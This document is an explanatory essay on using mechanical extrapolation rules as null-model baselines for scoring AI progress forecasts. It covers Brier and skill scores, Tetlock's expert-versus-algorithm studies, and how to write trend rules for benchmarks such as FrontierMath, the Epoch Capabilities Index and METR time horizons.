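# Mechanical extrapolation baselines as null models for skill in forecasting AI

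## What a mechanical baseline is and why a winning group needs one

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) predict what AI systems will be able to do by a stated date, or how widely people will use them. Researchers collect these forecasts in surveys and tournaments and score them after the dates have passed. They mostly compare groups of people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports on the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of experts (computer scientists, economists and technologists), superforecasters and the general public. Superforecasters are people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Other studies use the term "domain experts" for people who work in the field that a question is about.

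Many of the questions concern a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that developers use to test their systems, usually scored as the percentage answered correctly. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Forecasters might have to predict the score on a given day, or whether it will pass some level by then.

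Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better, though they too had expected too little. It is tempting to conclude that the experts understood AI better, and perhaps they did. But there is a duller explanation. People who work on AI may expect a lot of it on every question, and the period happened to be a fast one. In a slow period the same habit would have put them last. (The worry about what expertise is worth is older than AI forecasting: Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about its course.)

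One way to separate the two explanations is to score a simple rule alongside the people. The rule predicts fast progress everywhere and uses no other information. If it scores as well as the experts, special understanding isn't needed to explain their win.

### Ten questions and three groups

Suppose three groups forecast ten questions, each about whether AI will reach a certain milestone by a certain date. Eight resolve yes and two resolve no. Group A said 80% for all ten, Group B said 50% for all ten, and Group C said 70% for the eight that resolved yes and 30% for the two that resolved no.

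The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

N is the number of questions, p is the probability given to "yes", and y is the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete certainty in the wrong answer every time. Group A's squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 on each yes and 0.8² = 0.64 on each no. Over eight yeses and two noes, that adds up to 1.60, an average of 0.16 per question. Group B is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25, while Group C is off by 0.3 and scores 0.09.

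The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as the ones here.

So A beat B by a fair distance. A rule that gives 80% to every question would also score 0.16, since its forecasts are identical to A's, and anyone could apply it without reading the questions. A's win over B therefore shows no ability to tell one question from another. A won because it picked a higher number than B, which scored better on this set of questions.

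The 80% rule is a mechanical rule, a forecasting procedure, good or bad, that gives everyone the same result from the same data. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed comparisons of clinicians with formulas and counted any scheme with precisely reproducible predictions as mechanical, whether or not it was optimal. A mechanical rule becomes a baseline when researchers use its score as the standard that human forecasters must beat.

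How far a group beats the baseline is its skill score:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ baseline's error)

Group C's skill score against the 80% rule is 1 − 0.09/0.16, or 0.44, meaning its error was 44% lower than the rule's. Group A scores exactly 0, no better than the baseline, and Group B scores −0.56. The maximum score is 1, for perfect forecasts, and there is no minimum (Developmental Testbed Center, *Probabilistic Skill Scores*). *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) gives a more general formula, which divides the improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement that perfect foresight would have brought. Perfect foresight has a Brier score of 0, so with that score the general formula reduces to the one used here.

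### Disposition and insight

Suppose instead that AI progress had been slow and only two of the ten questions had resolved yes. A and B give the same answers as before. C again gives 70% to the questions that resolve yes and 30% to the others.

| | Forecasts | Brier score, eight yes | Skill against the 80% rule | Brier score, two yes | Skill against the 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% on everything | 0.16 | 0 | 0.52 | 0 |
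| Group B | 50% on everything | 0.25 | −0.56 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Group C | 70% on each yes, 30% on each no | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

Group A's score worsens from 0.16 to 0.52, which puts it far behind B, while Group C's score doesn't change. Group A had a disposition, a general leaning towards fast or slow forecasts that does not vary with the question. Group C had insight, which is knowledge that lets a forecaster tell the questions where progress will be fast from those where it will be slow.

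If a share r of the questions resolves yes, a forecaster who says p to all of them scores r(1 − r) + (p − r)². The score depends only on p and r, so it doesn't matter which questions resolve yes. With ten questions, A beats B whenever seven or more resolve yes. A single fast period is therefore a bit like a single coin toss between the optimists and the cautious, because one side would win even if neither had any skill.

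Brier's first example shows this. It had ten forecasts of the chance of rain, and rain fell three times. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, against 0.44 for one who relied on a past frequency of 20%. Brier noted that the first forecaster gets credit for seeing that the period would be unusual, even with no ability to tell a wet occasion from a dry one. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, a skill score of about 0.55 against the constant 30%. Those forecasters could therefore tell wet occasions from dry ones.

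Statisticians have a formal version of the distinction. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe a standard way to split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score of a "base rate judge", who gives every question the overall frequency of yes. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for every forecaster. Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities lie from the frequencies that followed them. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate the questions that came out yes from those that came out no. In the ten-question example, uncertainty is 0.16 in both periods, because 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.8 are equal. Group A has zero discrimination in both periods, and its miscalibration is zero in the fast period,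 by luck or judgment, and 0.36 in the slow one. Group C has the full 0.16 of discrimination in both. Its only remaining error is a miscalibration of 0.09, because it was timid and said 70% about things that always happened.

Timidity is also the easier fault to correct. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can in principle always fix miscalibration but cannot improve resolution, a forecaster's ability to separate cases. An analyst with enough past data could move C's forecasts of 70% and 30% towards 100% and 0%. No such correction would help A, because A's forecasts are all the same.

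A forecaster with a strong disposition can look like a genius on the questions that people remember. According to *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, a study of business forecasting, accurately predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment. The result came from a formal model and was consistent with two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasts. This matters for AI because the famous correct forecasts tend to be of startling progress. Someone who expects startling progress everywhere will be right whenever it happens, so assessing their skill requires looking at their forecasts on other questions too.

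### The rule as a null model

Researchers use a baseline to measure how much better people did than a rule. The same rule is a null model when they treat it as the "no insight" explanation that the evidence must rule out. The term is common in ecology. Gotelli (2001), in *Research frontiers in null model analysis*, defines the strategy as building a model that deliberately leaves out the mechanism under test, to see whether the pattern appears anyway.

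One of his cases concerns islands, which usually have fewer species per genus than mainlands do. Ecologists took this as a sign that closely related species compete and push each other out. But any small sample of species will have fewer species per genus than a large one, whether or not the species compete. In 1929 the botanist Maillefer worked out the expected numbers for plants by drawing species from a deck of shuffled cards. Later re-analyses using similar random draws suggest that island communities have slightly *more* species per genus than chance would give, the opposite of what the comparison with the mainland had implied. Comparing one group of forecasters with another carries the same risk, because the rival group's score doesn't show what a forecaster without insight would have scored.

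Gotelli stresses that a null model can include as much structure as the data warrant, provided it leaves out the mechanism of interest. A rule for testing AI forecasters can therefore be as bullish as we like, and it must be bullish if the winners were. If the rule in the example had given 60% to every question, it would have scored 0.20 in the fast period, and Group A would have had a skill score of 0.20 without any insight. The problem is worse in the table's slow period, where Group B said 50% to everything and still has a skill score of 0.52 against the 80% rule, only because the rule was too bullish. So a positive skill score is evidence of insight only if the rule is as bullish or bearish as the winner, or if the winner also beats rules that lean the other way.

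A trend rule fits a line to each benchmark's past scores and extends it, so it forecasts more progress on some benchmarks than on others. It uses only the published scores, without human judgment. Forecasters who only match its accuracy may well know which benchmarks are moving fast, but they have not shown that they know anything beyond the published scores.

### What follows from a tie

Suppose one group of forecasters beats another, but a mechanical rule that builds in the winners' disposition and no insight scores as well as they did. Forecasters with only that disposition would have won by the same margin, so the win is not evidence of insight, though the winners may still have it.

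A fourth group illustrates the second half of the inference. Group D says 60% to the eight questions that resolve yes and 40% to the two that resolve no. It is off by 0.4 every time and scores 0.16, the same as the 80% rule. Yet D separated the questions perfectly, just as C did, and its only fault was keeping its probabilities too close to 50%. In the slow period D would again score 0.16, while the rule's score would worsen to 0.52. A group can therefore tie with the rule in total score and still have real knowledge, which is a reason to look at discrimination as well. The main objection to the first half of the inference is that expecting a fast period may itself be a kind of knowledge.

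A group of forecasters can beat a rival group without beating a simple rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI results that came about. Across all subjects, however, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms. *The copier line*, an analysis of a public ranking of forecasting systems called ForecastBench, separates the question of whether an AI matches the superforecasters from whether either matches the market price that both could see. Of 527 entries, 437 scored significantly worse than the market, so their makers would have done better to copy the price.

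Beating the rule does not prove that a group has skill. Gotelli allows that when a null model fails, this is some evidence for the mechanism it left out, but never proof. The group may also have been lucky. If Group C had picked two questions at random to call slow, it would have had a 1 in 45 chance of picking the right pair, which is unlikely for one group but not surprising when many enter. The skill score can also mislead when there are few questions. Wheatcroft gives an example with numerical forecasts in which two systems are equally accurate by construction, so the skill score of one against the other should average zero. With N forecasts it instead averages −2/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten forecasts. He prefers the difference between the two systems' scores, which does not have this bias.

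A comparison that respects all this has five steps, and the order matters.

1. Write the rules. Each one has to be an instruction that two strangers with the same data would carry out identically, and at least one should share the disposition that might explain the win.
2. Fix them before anyone knows the outcomes. The 80% in the example was the best possible constant for a set in which eight of ten resolved yes, and nobody could have known that beforehand.
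3. Score people and rules on the same questions with the same measure. Grove and Meehl threw out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to judge the difficult cases while the formula had to predict them all.
4. Test whether the gap between the group and the rule is larger than luck would produce with that number of questions.
5. Interpret the result. A clear win over a rule with the same leaning supports insight. After a tie, the group's insight remains an open question, and its victory over the other group can't be used to settle it.

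## How experts were compared with simple algorithms before AI

Researchers had scored experts against mechanical rules for decades before anyone did so for forecasts about AI. The best-known case is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which Philip Tetlock reported on almost twenty years of collecting and checking political forecasts. His 284 experts made about 28,000 forecasts. Tetlock writes in the first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, that he found them in universities, government and think tanks. A typical expert had a doctorate and 12 years' experience. They forecast one, three or five years ahead, both within and outside their own specialties.

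Every question offered three outcomes, roughly "no change", "more" and "less". In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins gives two examples: whether a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election, and whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes, so 2, 5 and 3 meant 20%, 50% and 30%. A rule can answer in the same format, so the comparison was easy to set up. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination, the two parts of the Brier score that depend on the forecaster.

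### What the rules took in and put out

The crudest rule was the "chimp", named after a chimpanzee throwing darts. It gave each of the three outcomes 33% and needed no data. Exactly one of the three outcomes happens each time, so a third of its forecasts come true and its calibration is perfect by construction. This makes it harder to beat than it looks. An expert needs discrimination to beat it, and a bold expert with little discrimination will score worse.

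Base-rate rules gave each outcome a probability equal to its frequency in comparable cases. That probability depends on which years are counted. If governments kept their position in half of recent elections but in two-thirds of elections over a longer period, the forecast could be 50% or 67%. An expert could have looked up either figure before making a forecast, but could not have known the frequency from the forecast period itself.

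Extrapolation rules used only the recent history of the case in question, such as inflation in one country, and predicted that the trend would continue. A cautious version gave continuation a moderate probability, and an aggressive version gave it a very high one. Which version scores better depends on how often trends last. For example, a rule that gives continuation 100% gets a better Brier score than one that gives it 60% only if trends continue more than 80% of the time.

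The most elaborate rules were generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, which are a standard tool in economics. A very simple one looks like this:

yₜ = a + b·yₜ₋₁ + c·xₜ₋₁ + error

Here y is the thing to forecast, say GDP growth, and x is something that may affect it, say interest rates. "Autoregressive" means that the model uses earlier values of y. "Distributed lag" means that it uses earlier values of x, usually from several periods, though only one is shown here. A computer estimates a, b and c from past data. Suppose they are 1, 0.6 and −0.1. If growth was 2.5% last year and interest rates were 4%, the model forecasts growth of 1 + 1.5 − 0.4 = 2.1%. If its errors are normally distributed and about one percentage point in size, there is a 36% chance of growth below 1.75%, a 51% chance of growth in the middle band and a 13% chance of anything higher.

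The table shows the forecast each rule might produce for the GDP question, using illustrative numbers for a country where growth has stayed near 2.5% for some years.

| Rule | What it takes in | Below 1.75% | 1.75% to 3.25% | Above 3.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimp | Nothing | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Base rate | Past growth in comparable countries | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Cautious extrapolation | This country's recent growth | 20% | 60% | 20% |
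| Aggressive extrapolation | This country's recent growth | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Lag model | This country's recent growth and interest rates | 36% | 51% | 13% |

A lag model needs a numerical history. In *Book review* (2006), Bayesian Investor could guess where that history came from for inflation, but was puzzled about what numerical history there could be for the end of apartheid. This is a reason to be careful about applying the lag models' results to events that happen once.

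### How people and rules ranked

The lag models were easily the most accurate, followed by the extrapolation rules and then the experts, who according to Collins barely beat the chimp baseline. Berkeley undergraduates did much worse than the experts. Tetlock also found that experts did no better in their own fields than in others, though they were more confident in their own.

Accounts of the book *Expert Political Judgment* differ on how badly the experts lost to algorithms. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, describes a chart from the book that plots people and rules by calibration and discrimination. He reads it as showing that simple extrapolation of the individual case beat all the humans and that many experts did worse than chance. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, writes that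 the average forecaster beat or tied some of the algorithms and lost badly only to the more sophisticated ones. Both could be right if the algorithms that people beat were the cruder base-rate rules.

Tetlock thinks reviewers made the experts look worse than they were. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, he, Karvetski and colleagues write that experts had trouble beating base rates on leadership turnover, policy changes and economic indicators, and struggled to do better than people from other fields. Tetlock's book did not show that experts were no better than chimps. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he calls British commentators' use of the book to dismiss expert opinion on Brexit "a somewhat dangerous misreading".

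According to LeCompte's review, people tended to give too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and experts did this more than people from other fields. This bias matters a good deal for forecasting AI.

The same problem affects the book's most famous finding about people. Tetlock sorted his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many small ones, and found that the foxes were more accurate. But LeCompte attributes the hedgehogs' poor record to their predicting change even more often than the foxes did. On questions where the status quo usually holds, that difference alone would have made the foxes more accurate. However, the foxes also discriminated better between events that happened and events that didn't, which a constant leaning can't explain. So foxes probably had some insight that hedgehogs lacked, although even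 the most foxlike experts did much worse than the lag models.

### Objections

The economist Bryan Caplan argued that Tetlock was too hard on the experts. Tetlock asked difficult questions with a narrow choice of answers, which made random guessing look better. For example, forecasters could not choose an answer in which GDP grew by a million per cent, so the experts got no credit for knowing that it wouldn't. Caplan thought the experts would have looked better if Tetlock had included some "dumb" questions. He also thought that the undergraduates' very poor scores deserved more attention.

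Collins grants much of this but replies that the chimp is the wrong standard. The experts should have beaten the extrapolation rules, and they didn't. This reply seems largely right to me, since easy questions would have helped the rules too. Extrapolating from growth of 2.5% also rules out a figure of a million next year. Caplan's objection can therefore explain why the experts scored so close to the chimp, but it explains much less well why they scored worse than the extrapolation rules.

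The reply holds only for questions that a rule can answer from the record. Experts may know of something the record doesn't contain, such as a secret negotiation, so a wider choice of questions might have improved the experts' results more than the rules' results.

Another defence, from Collins, is that the experts had nothing at stake in the survey and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* adds that subjective guesses by lone individuals are hardly forecasting at its best. These points limit the conclusion to quick individual judgments. But Collins also says that people with years of study behind them should have had an advantage in their own field even when answering quickly.

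The lag models would have had an unfair advantage over the experts if the modellers estimated a, b and c from the whole series, rather than only from data the experts could have looked up at the time of each forecast. Kokotajlo, who takes the models' success as strong evidence for forecasting from past cases, admits that he doesn't know much about the model involved. Forecasts published in advance avoid the problem, and *Judging Judgment*, a response to Tetlock, cites hundreds of them in arguing that some political models outperform experts. The extrapolation rules are less likely to have benefited from hindsight, because they need only data from the recent past.

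Finally, a model can do well for years and then fail. Cato Unbound's example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that relied on sophisticated models and collapsed in 1998. A rule that extends the past will miss a turning point unless its data contain some sign of it. Experts could in principle predict one, but they also predict many that never happen, and Tetlock's scores count both the correct predictions and the false alarms.

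### Borders and bombs over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few much longer-range questions. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people about a similar list, and about 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022. They had chosen things that change slowly, and left out countries such as Iceland that nobody expected to build a bomb.

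Two simple rules served as baselines for the forecasters. The no-change rule gave every change a probability of zero. The base-rate rule gave every question the actual frequency of change among questions with the same time horizon, which nobody could have known in advance. This is the best possible constant forecast for that horizon, so a group can beat it only by distinguishing questions where change is more likely from those where it is less likely.

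| Brier score | Base-rate rule | No-change rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

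On nuclear status, the experts tied with the rules at five years, but their skill score against the base-rate rule was about 0.67 at ten years and 0.50 at 25 years. On borders, experts and non-experts both beat both rules at every horizon, and by about the same amount, so both groups could tell which borders were at risk.

The nuclear experts outperformed non-experts because they better distinguished countries that would go nuclear from those that would not, rather than because they gave generally higher or lower probabilities. In 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country did go nuclear and 9% to the others, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Across all horizons, the experts' Brier score was 0.034 and the non-experts' was 0.057. Calibration accounts for only 0.001 of that gap, and discrimination for nearly all the rest.

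This is good evidence of insight, but there isn't much of it. The statistical test treated 126 combinations of question and horizon as separate cases, but they depended on just three events: the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the North Korean test of 2006. Only four of the 1988 forecasters and 11 of the 1997 ones counted as nuclear experts. Sceptics can also object that the experts scored well by dismissing obvious non-starters such as Sweden, so Tetlock and colleagues looked at the hard cases alone. The experts still came out ahead when the comparison covered the three countries that went nuclear plus Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. This check is more informative than counting only the three that went nuclear, which would favour anyone who gives high probabilities.

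In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No such attack occurred, so the experts scored better than the others, and the no-change rule scored best, with a perfect zero. If there had been an attack, the experts would have scored worse than the others. One outcome on one question can't show whether the experts knew more about nuclear risk or just tended to expect less trouble in general.

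### Weather, clinics and sales

Weather forecasters have long compared their forecasts with two simple rules. Persistence predicts that tomorrow will be like today, and climatology predicts the long-run average for the time of year. Persistence is usually harder to beat a few hours ahead, while climatology is usually harder to beat a few weeks ahead, so a forecaster who beats one may still do worse than the other.

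In psychology the argument goes back to Paul Meehl, who asked in 1954 whether clinicians predict better than formulas. Grove and Meehl's later review found that formulas nearly always did at least as well as clinicians. Robyn Dawes showed that even crude formulas that just add up the right variables can work well. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that four yes-or-no questions might reproduce much of the nuclear experts' judgment, including whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether it sees a threat to its existence. Choosing the questions still takes insight, even though the resulting rule would be mechanical.

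More than 250 individuals and teams entered a 2024 contest to predict 13 weeks of online sales, and only a few beat the no-change forecast, according to the organiser, Nicolas Vandeput, in Foresight (2025). One entrant came 12th by submitting the no-change forecast. The winner's error was 46.4%, against 50.7% for no change and 80.5% for a 12-week moving average, giving a skill score of 0.08 relative to no change and 0.42 relative to the moving average. Vandeput says the moving average did so much worse because it included the year-end shopping season and so predicted too much for the weeks after it. He normally considers the no-change forecast too easy to beat.

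### What carries over to AI

Tetlock's method can be applied to AI forecasts with little change, but his results are harder to apply because they come from questions on which the status quo often persisted.

If change occurs on a share r of the questions, the no-change rule has a Brier score of r, and the best constant forecast scores r − r². For nuclear status over 25 years, r was 0.12, and the two rules scored almost the same. If AI reaches eight of ten milestones, the no-change rule scores 0.80 and the best constant forecast 0.16. Benchmark scores rarely stay the same for long, and on FrontierMath a no-change forecast made at the end of 2025 would have been 54 points too low by September 2026. Beating the no-change rule on such questions is therefore little evidence of skill. Rules that expect progress are harder to beat, but their AI versions need some care to write.

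A tendency to predict change made Tetlock's experts less accurate, but it would have improved their scores in a period of fast AI progress.

AI questions also differ in how much data a rule can use. In 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock said that algorithms do best with long economic series and poorly on civil wars or trade negotiations, where there is too little data to learn from. Benchmarks fall in between, because they produce numbers but often for only a year or two before developers move on to a harder test. Kokotajlo cautions that research on geopolitical questions doesn't directly show how predictable advanced AI is. A superforecaster he interviewed guessed that the falling price of computing hardware would be fairly easy to forecast and the appearance of new technologies very hard. If that is right, a trend rule will be hard to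 beat on some AI questions and of little use on others.

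## Writing the rules for AI questions

A usable rule specifies a data source, a cut-off date for information, a formula, and the form of the answer. If it leaves any of these open, two people can follow it and get different numbers. For example, "the best score so far" on the FrontierMath benchmark could mean either of two figures. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24%. Four months later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave its forecasters a starting figure of 19%, because it relied on tests by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark.

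Suppose the best score on some benchmark was 12% a year ago and is 24% now. The table shows each rule's forecast for a year from now, where s is the current score and r is the score a year ago.

| Rule | Formula | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No-change | s | 24% |
| Trend, linear scale | s + (s − r) | 36% |
| Trend, log-odds scale | current odds × (current odds ÷ last year's odds), turned back into a percentage | 42% |
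| Trend, constant ratio | s × (s ÷ r) | 48% |
| Gap-closing, with f = 0.5 | s + f(100 − s) | 62% |

All five are mechanical, and the highest forecast is more than twice the lowest.

### The no-change rule

The no-change rule forecasts that a quantity will stay at its latest value before the cut-off date. On a yes/no question, it gives 0% to any milestone that AI has not yet reached. It suits quantities that drift slowly or can move either way, such as public opinion. In forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra started from a poll in which optimism about AI led pessimism by 4.4 points. She forecast a lead of 4 points a year later, which matches the no-change forecast after rounding.

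A no-change forecast is a poor baseline for records. The best score ever achieved on a benchmark can't fall, so no change is the lowest forecast that makes sense. For this reason, the panel's organisers raised any FrontierMath forecast below 19% to 19%. If the score rises at all, anyone who predicted a rise will be closer than the no-change forecast, unless they predicted at least twice the actual rise.

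### Trend rules and the choice of scale

When a trend rule has only two past values, its line passes through both. With more, the usual method is least squares, which picks the a and b in y = a + b × time that minimize the sum of squared distances between the line and the data. The rule must also define y, and this choice often matters more than the fitting.

If y is the score itself, the extrapolation adds the same number of points each year. The benchmark gained 12 points last year, so the forecast is another 12, which gives 36%. If y is the logarithm of the score, the extrapolation multiplies the score by the same factor each year. The score doubled last year, so the forecast is another doubling, to 48%.

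On the log-odds scale, y is ln(s/(100 − s)), so equal steps in y multiply the odds by equal factors. A model that scores 24% gets 24 answers right for every 76 it gets wrong, so its odds are 24/76, or 0.316. A year ago the odds were 12/88, or 0.136, so they have grown by a factor of 2.32. The same growth again brings them to 0.731, which is a score of 0.731/1.731, or 42%.

The gap between the scales widens with time. Three years out, the linear rule gives 60%, the log-odds rule 80% and the constant ratio 192%, which is impossible.

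Todd attributes part of his own underestimates to not fully seeing how much a small gain means at the bottom of the scale, where going from 2% to 4% counts for as much as a later rise from 10% to 20%. The two rises are equal on a ratio scale and roughly equal on a log-odds scale, where going from 2% to 4% matches going from 10% to 18.5%. The two scales differ more at higher percentages, where the same step from 50% leads to 67% on the log-odds scale but 100% on the ratio scale.

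There is a reason to prefer log-odds for benchmarks. Most contain some easy problems, many middling ones and some very hard ones, so scores tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this S-shape with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when the problems are close together in difficulty. The function σ, the inverse of log-odds, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The log-odds of the score therefore equal α(C − D). If capability grows by a steady amount each year, the log-odds rise in a straight line, but the score doesn't.

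That argument depends on steady growth, but FrontierMath scores did not grow steadily. Epoch's 19% dates from mid-April 2025, and the score was 40% at the end of that year. Extending the change by another eight and a half months, to mid-September 2026, gives 61% on the linear scale, 65% in log-odds and 84% by ratio. The actual score was 94%. The ratio came closest, but that is not a good reason to adopt it, because its next step would be 177%, well above the maximum possible score.

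For quantities that start tiny, the ratio scale works well for a while. One panel question asked what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide, and put the share at 0.27% at the end of 2024. Dan Mayland, the subject of the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He had considered regulation, manufacturing and the plans of Tesla's Elon Musk, but doubling 0.27% every year gives the same two figures, so he can't score better or worse than that rule on this question. The rule eventually fails, because three more doublings after 2030 would take the share to 138%.

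### Ceilings, jumps and short series

The log-odds formula assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%, but some don't. Guessing on a test with four options per question scores 25%, and a test with mistakes in its answer key may have a top score well below 100%. Replacing the odds with (s − floor)/(ceiling − s) corrects for this. For a four-option test that went from 40% to 55%, the plain log-odds rule forecasts 69% and the corrected rule forecasts 73%. In the 12% to 24% example, a ceiling of 90% hardly changes the forecast for next year, but it lowers the three-year forecast from 80% to 74%. A score of 0% has no log-odds and no ratio, so the rule must specify how to handle it, such as by starting from the first score above the floor.

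Jumps in a record score are harder to correct for. The record stays flat until somebody releases a better model, and then it leaps. Cotra registered her forecasts for 2025 on 13 December 2024, when the best FrontierMath score was about 2%. OpenAI reported 24% about a week later. Any rule that used the latest score would have given very different forecasts on the two dates, though the pace of AI had changed little. Reading the record at fixed intervals, such as the end of each quarter, and fitting a line through several readings makes the forecast less dependent on one release but doesn't remove the problem.

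A mechanical baseline also needs a history of scores, which many benchmarks lack. FrontierMath was less than two months old when o3 made its jump. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that scores on leading benchmarks often get close to the maximum within two years of release. By the time there are enough scores to fit a dependable line, there may be little left to forecast. Early scores are also the least informative. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores on them come from the flat bottom of the S-curve.

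When a longer history is available, the rule must specify how much of it to use. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one. A trend rule won't produce that kind of compromise unless it is written into the formula. A line fitted to the last twelve months projects the new pace forward, while one fitted to the last four years projects a slowdown.

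### Trends in composite measures

One way around short series is to combine many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with the S-curve formula above. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. Two models can be compared without being tested on the same benchmark, provided that enough other models link the benchmarks they were tested on. If one did well on an easy benchmark and the other did equally well on a much harder one, the second gets the higher capability.

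The units are arbitrary. In the paper, zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark. GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models' scores rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The public index uses larger numbers. At the end of 2025, its top score was 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year.

A trend rule for the index adds the yearly gain to the current capability. To forecast one benchmark, it then puts the new capability back into the formula. If a benchmark is at 24% and the gain is 0.55 units, the forecast for next year is 42% with an α of 1.5. If α is 3, because the problems are all of similar difficulty, the forecast is 62%. The same progress in AI can therefore raise the score much more on one benchmark than on another.

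Cotra's forecasts followed such a rule up to a point and then relied on judgment. Adding 15.5 to 154 gives 169.5, and she forecast 169 for the end of 2026, which she converted to about 85% on FrontierMath. Anyone with the index could have done the same. She then lowered the figure to about 80% because she thought progress would probably slow near the top. But the S-curve already flattens there, so she may have allowed for the slowdown twice. FrontierMath scores had passed both figures by September.

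One weakness of the index as a baseline is that it describes each model by a single number, although models specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The size of a "unit" also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but make past progress look faster or slower.

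METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure that is easier to picture, called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR finds out how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt them all. It then fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That is the time a skilled person would need, and the model may finish such a task in minutes.

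Time horizons have no ceiling, so the natural trend rule is a constant ratio:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time in months)

Small differences in the doubling time change the extrapolation a lot. Starting from 4 hours 49 minutes, twelve months of progress gives 19 hours with a doubling time of six months, 25 hours with five and 39 hours with four. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours implies a doubling time of just over five months.

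She also pointed out that METR would have to write new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately. A rule may therefore forecast a value that nobody can check, and new tasks can also shift the measured trend.

The index and the time horizon largely follow the same trend, so using both as baselines adds little to using one. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with their capability measure, which explained 85% of the logarithm's variation among models. A steady climb on the index therefore corresponds to a steady doubling of the horizon. The two baselines can also share an error. Extended for three years, to October 2028, the capability trend implied a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

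### Always-fast rules

Trend rules use each benchmark's recent rate of progress. An always-fast rule ignores that rate and forecasts the same fast progress on every question, as the 80% rule did in the ten-question example. For quantities without a ceiling, such as company revenue, the forecast can be a constant multiple, such as tripling each year.

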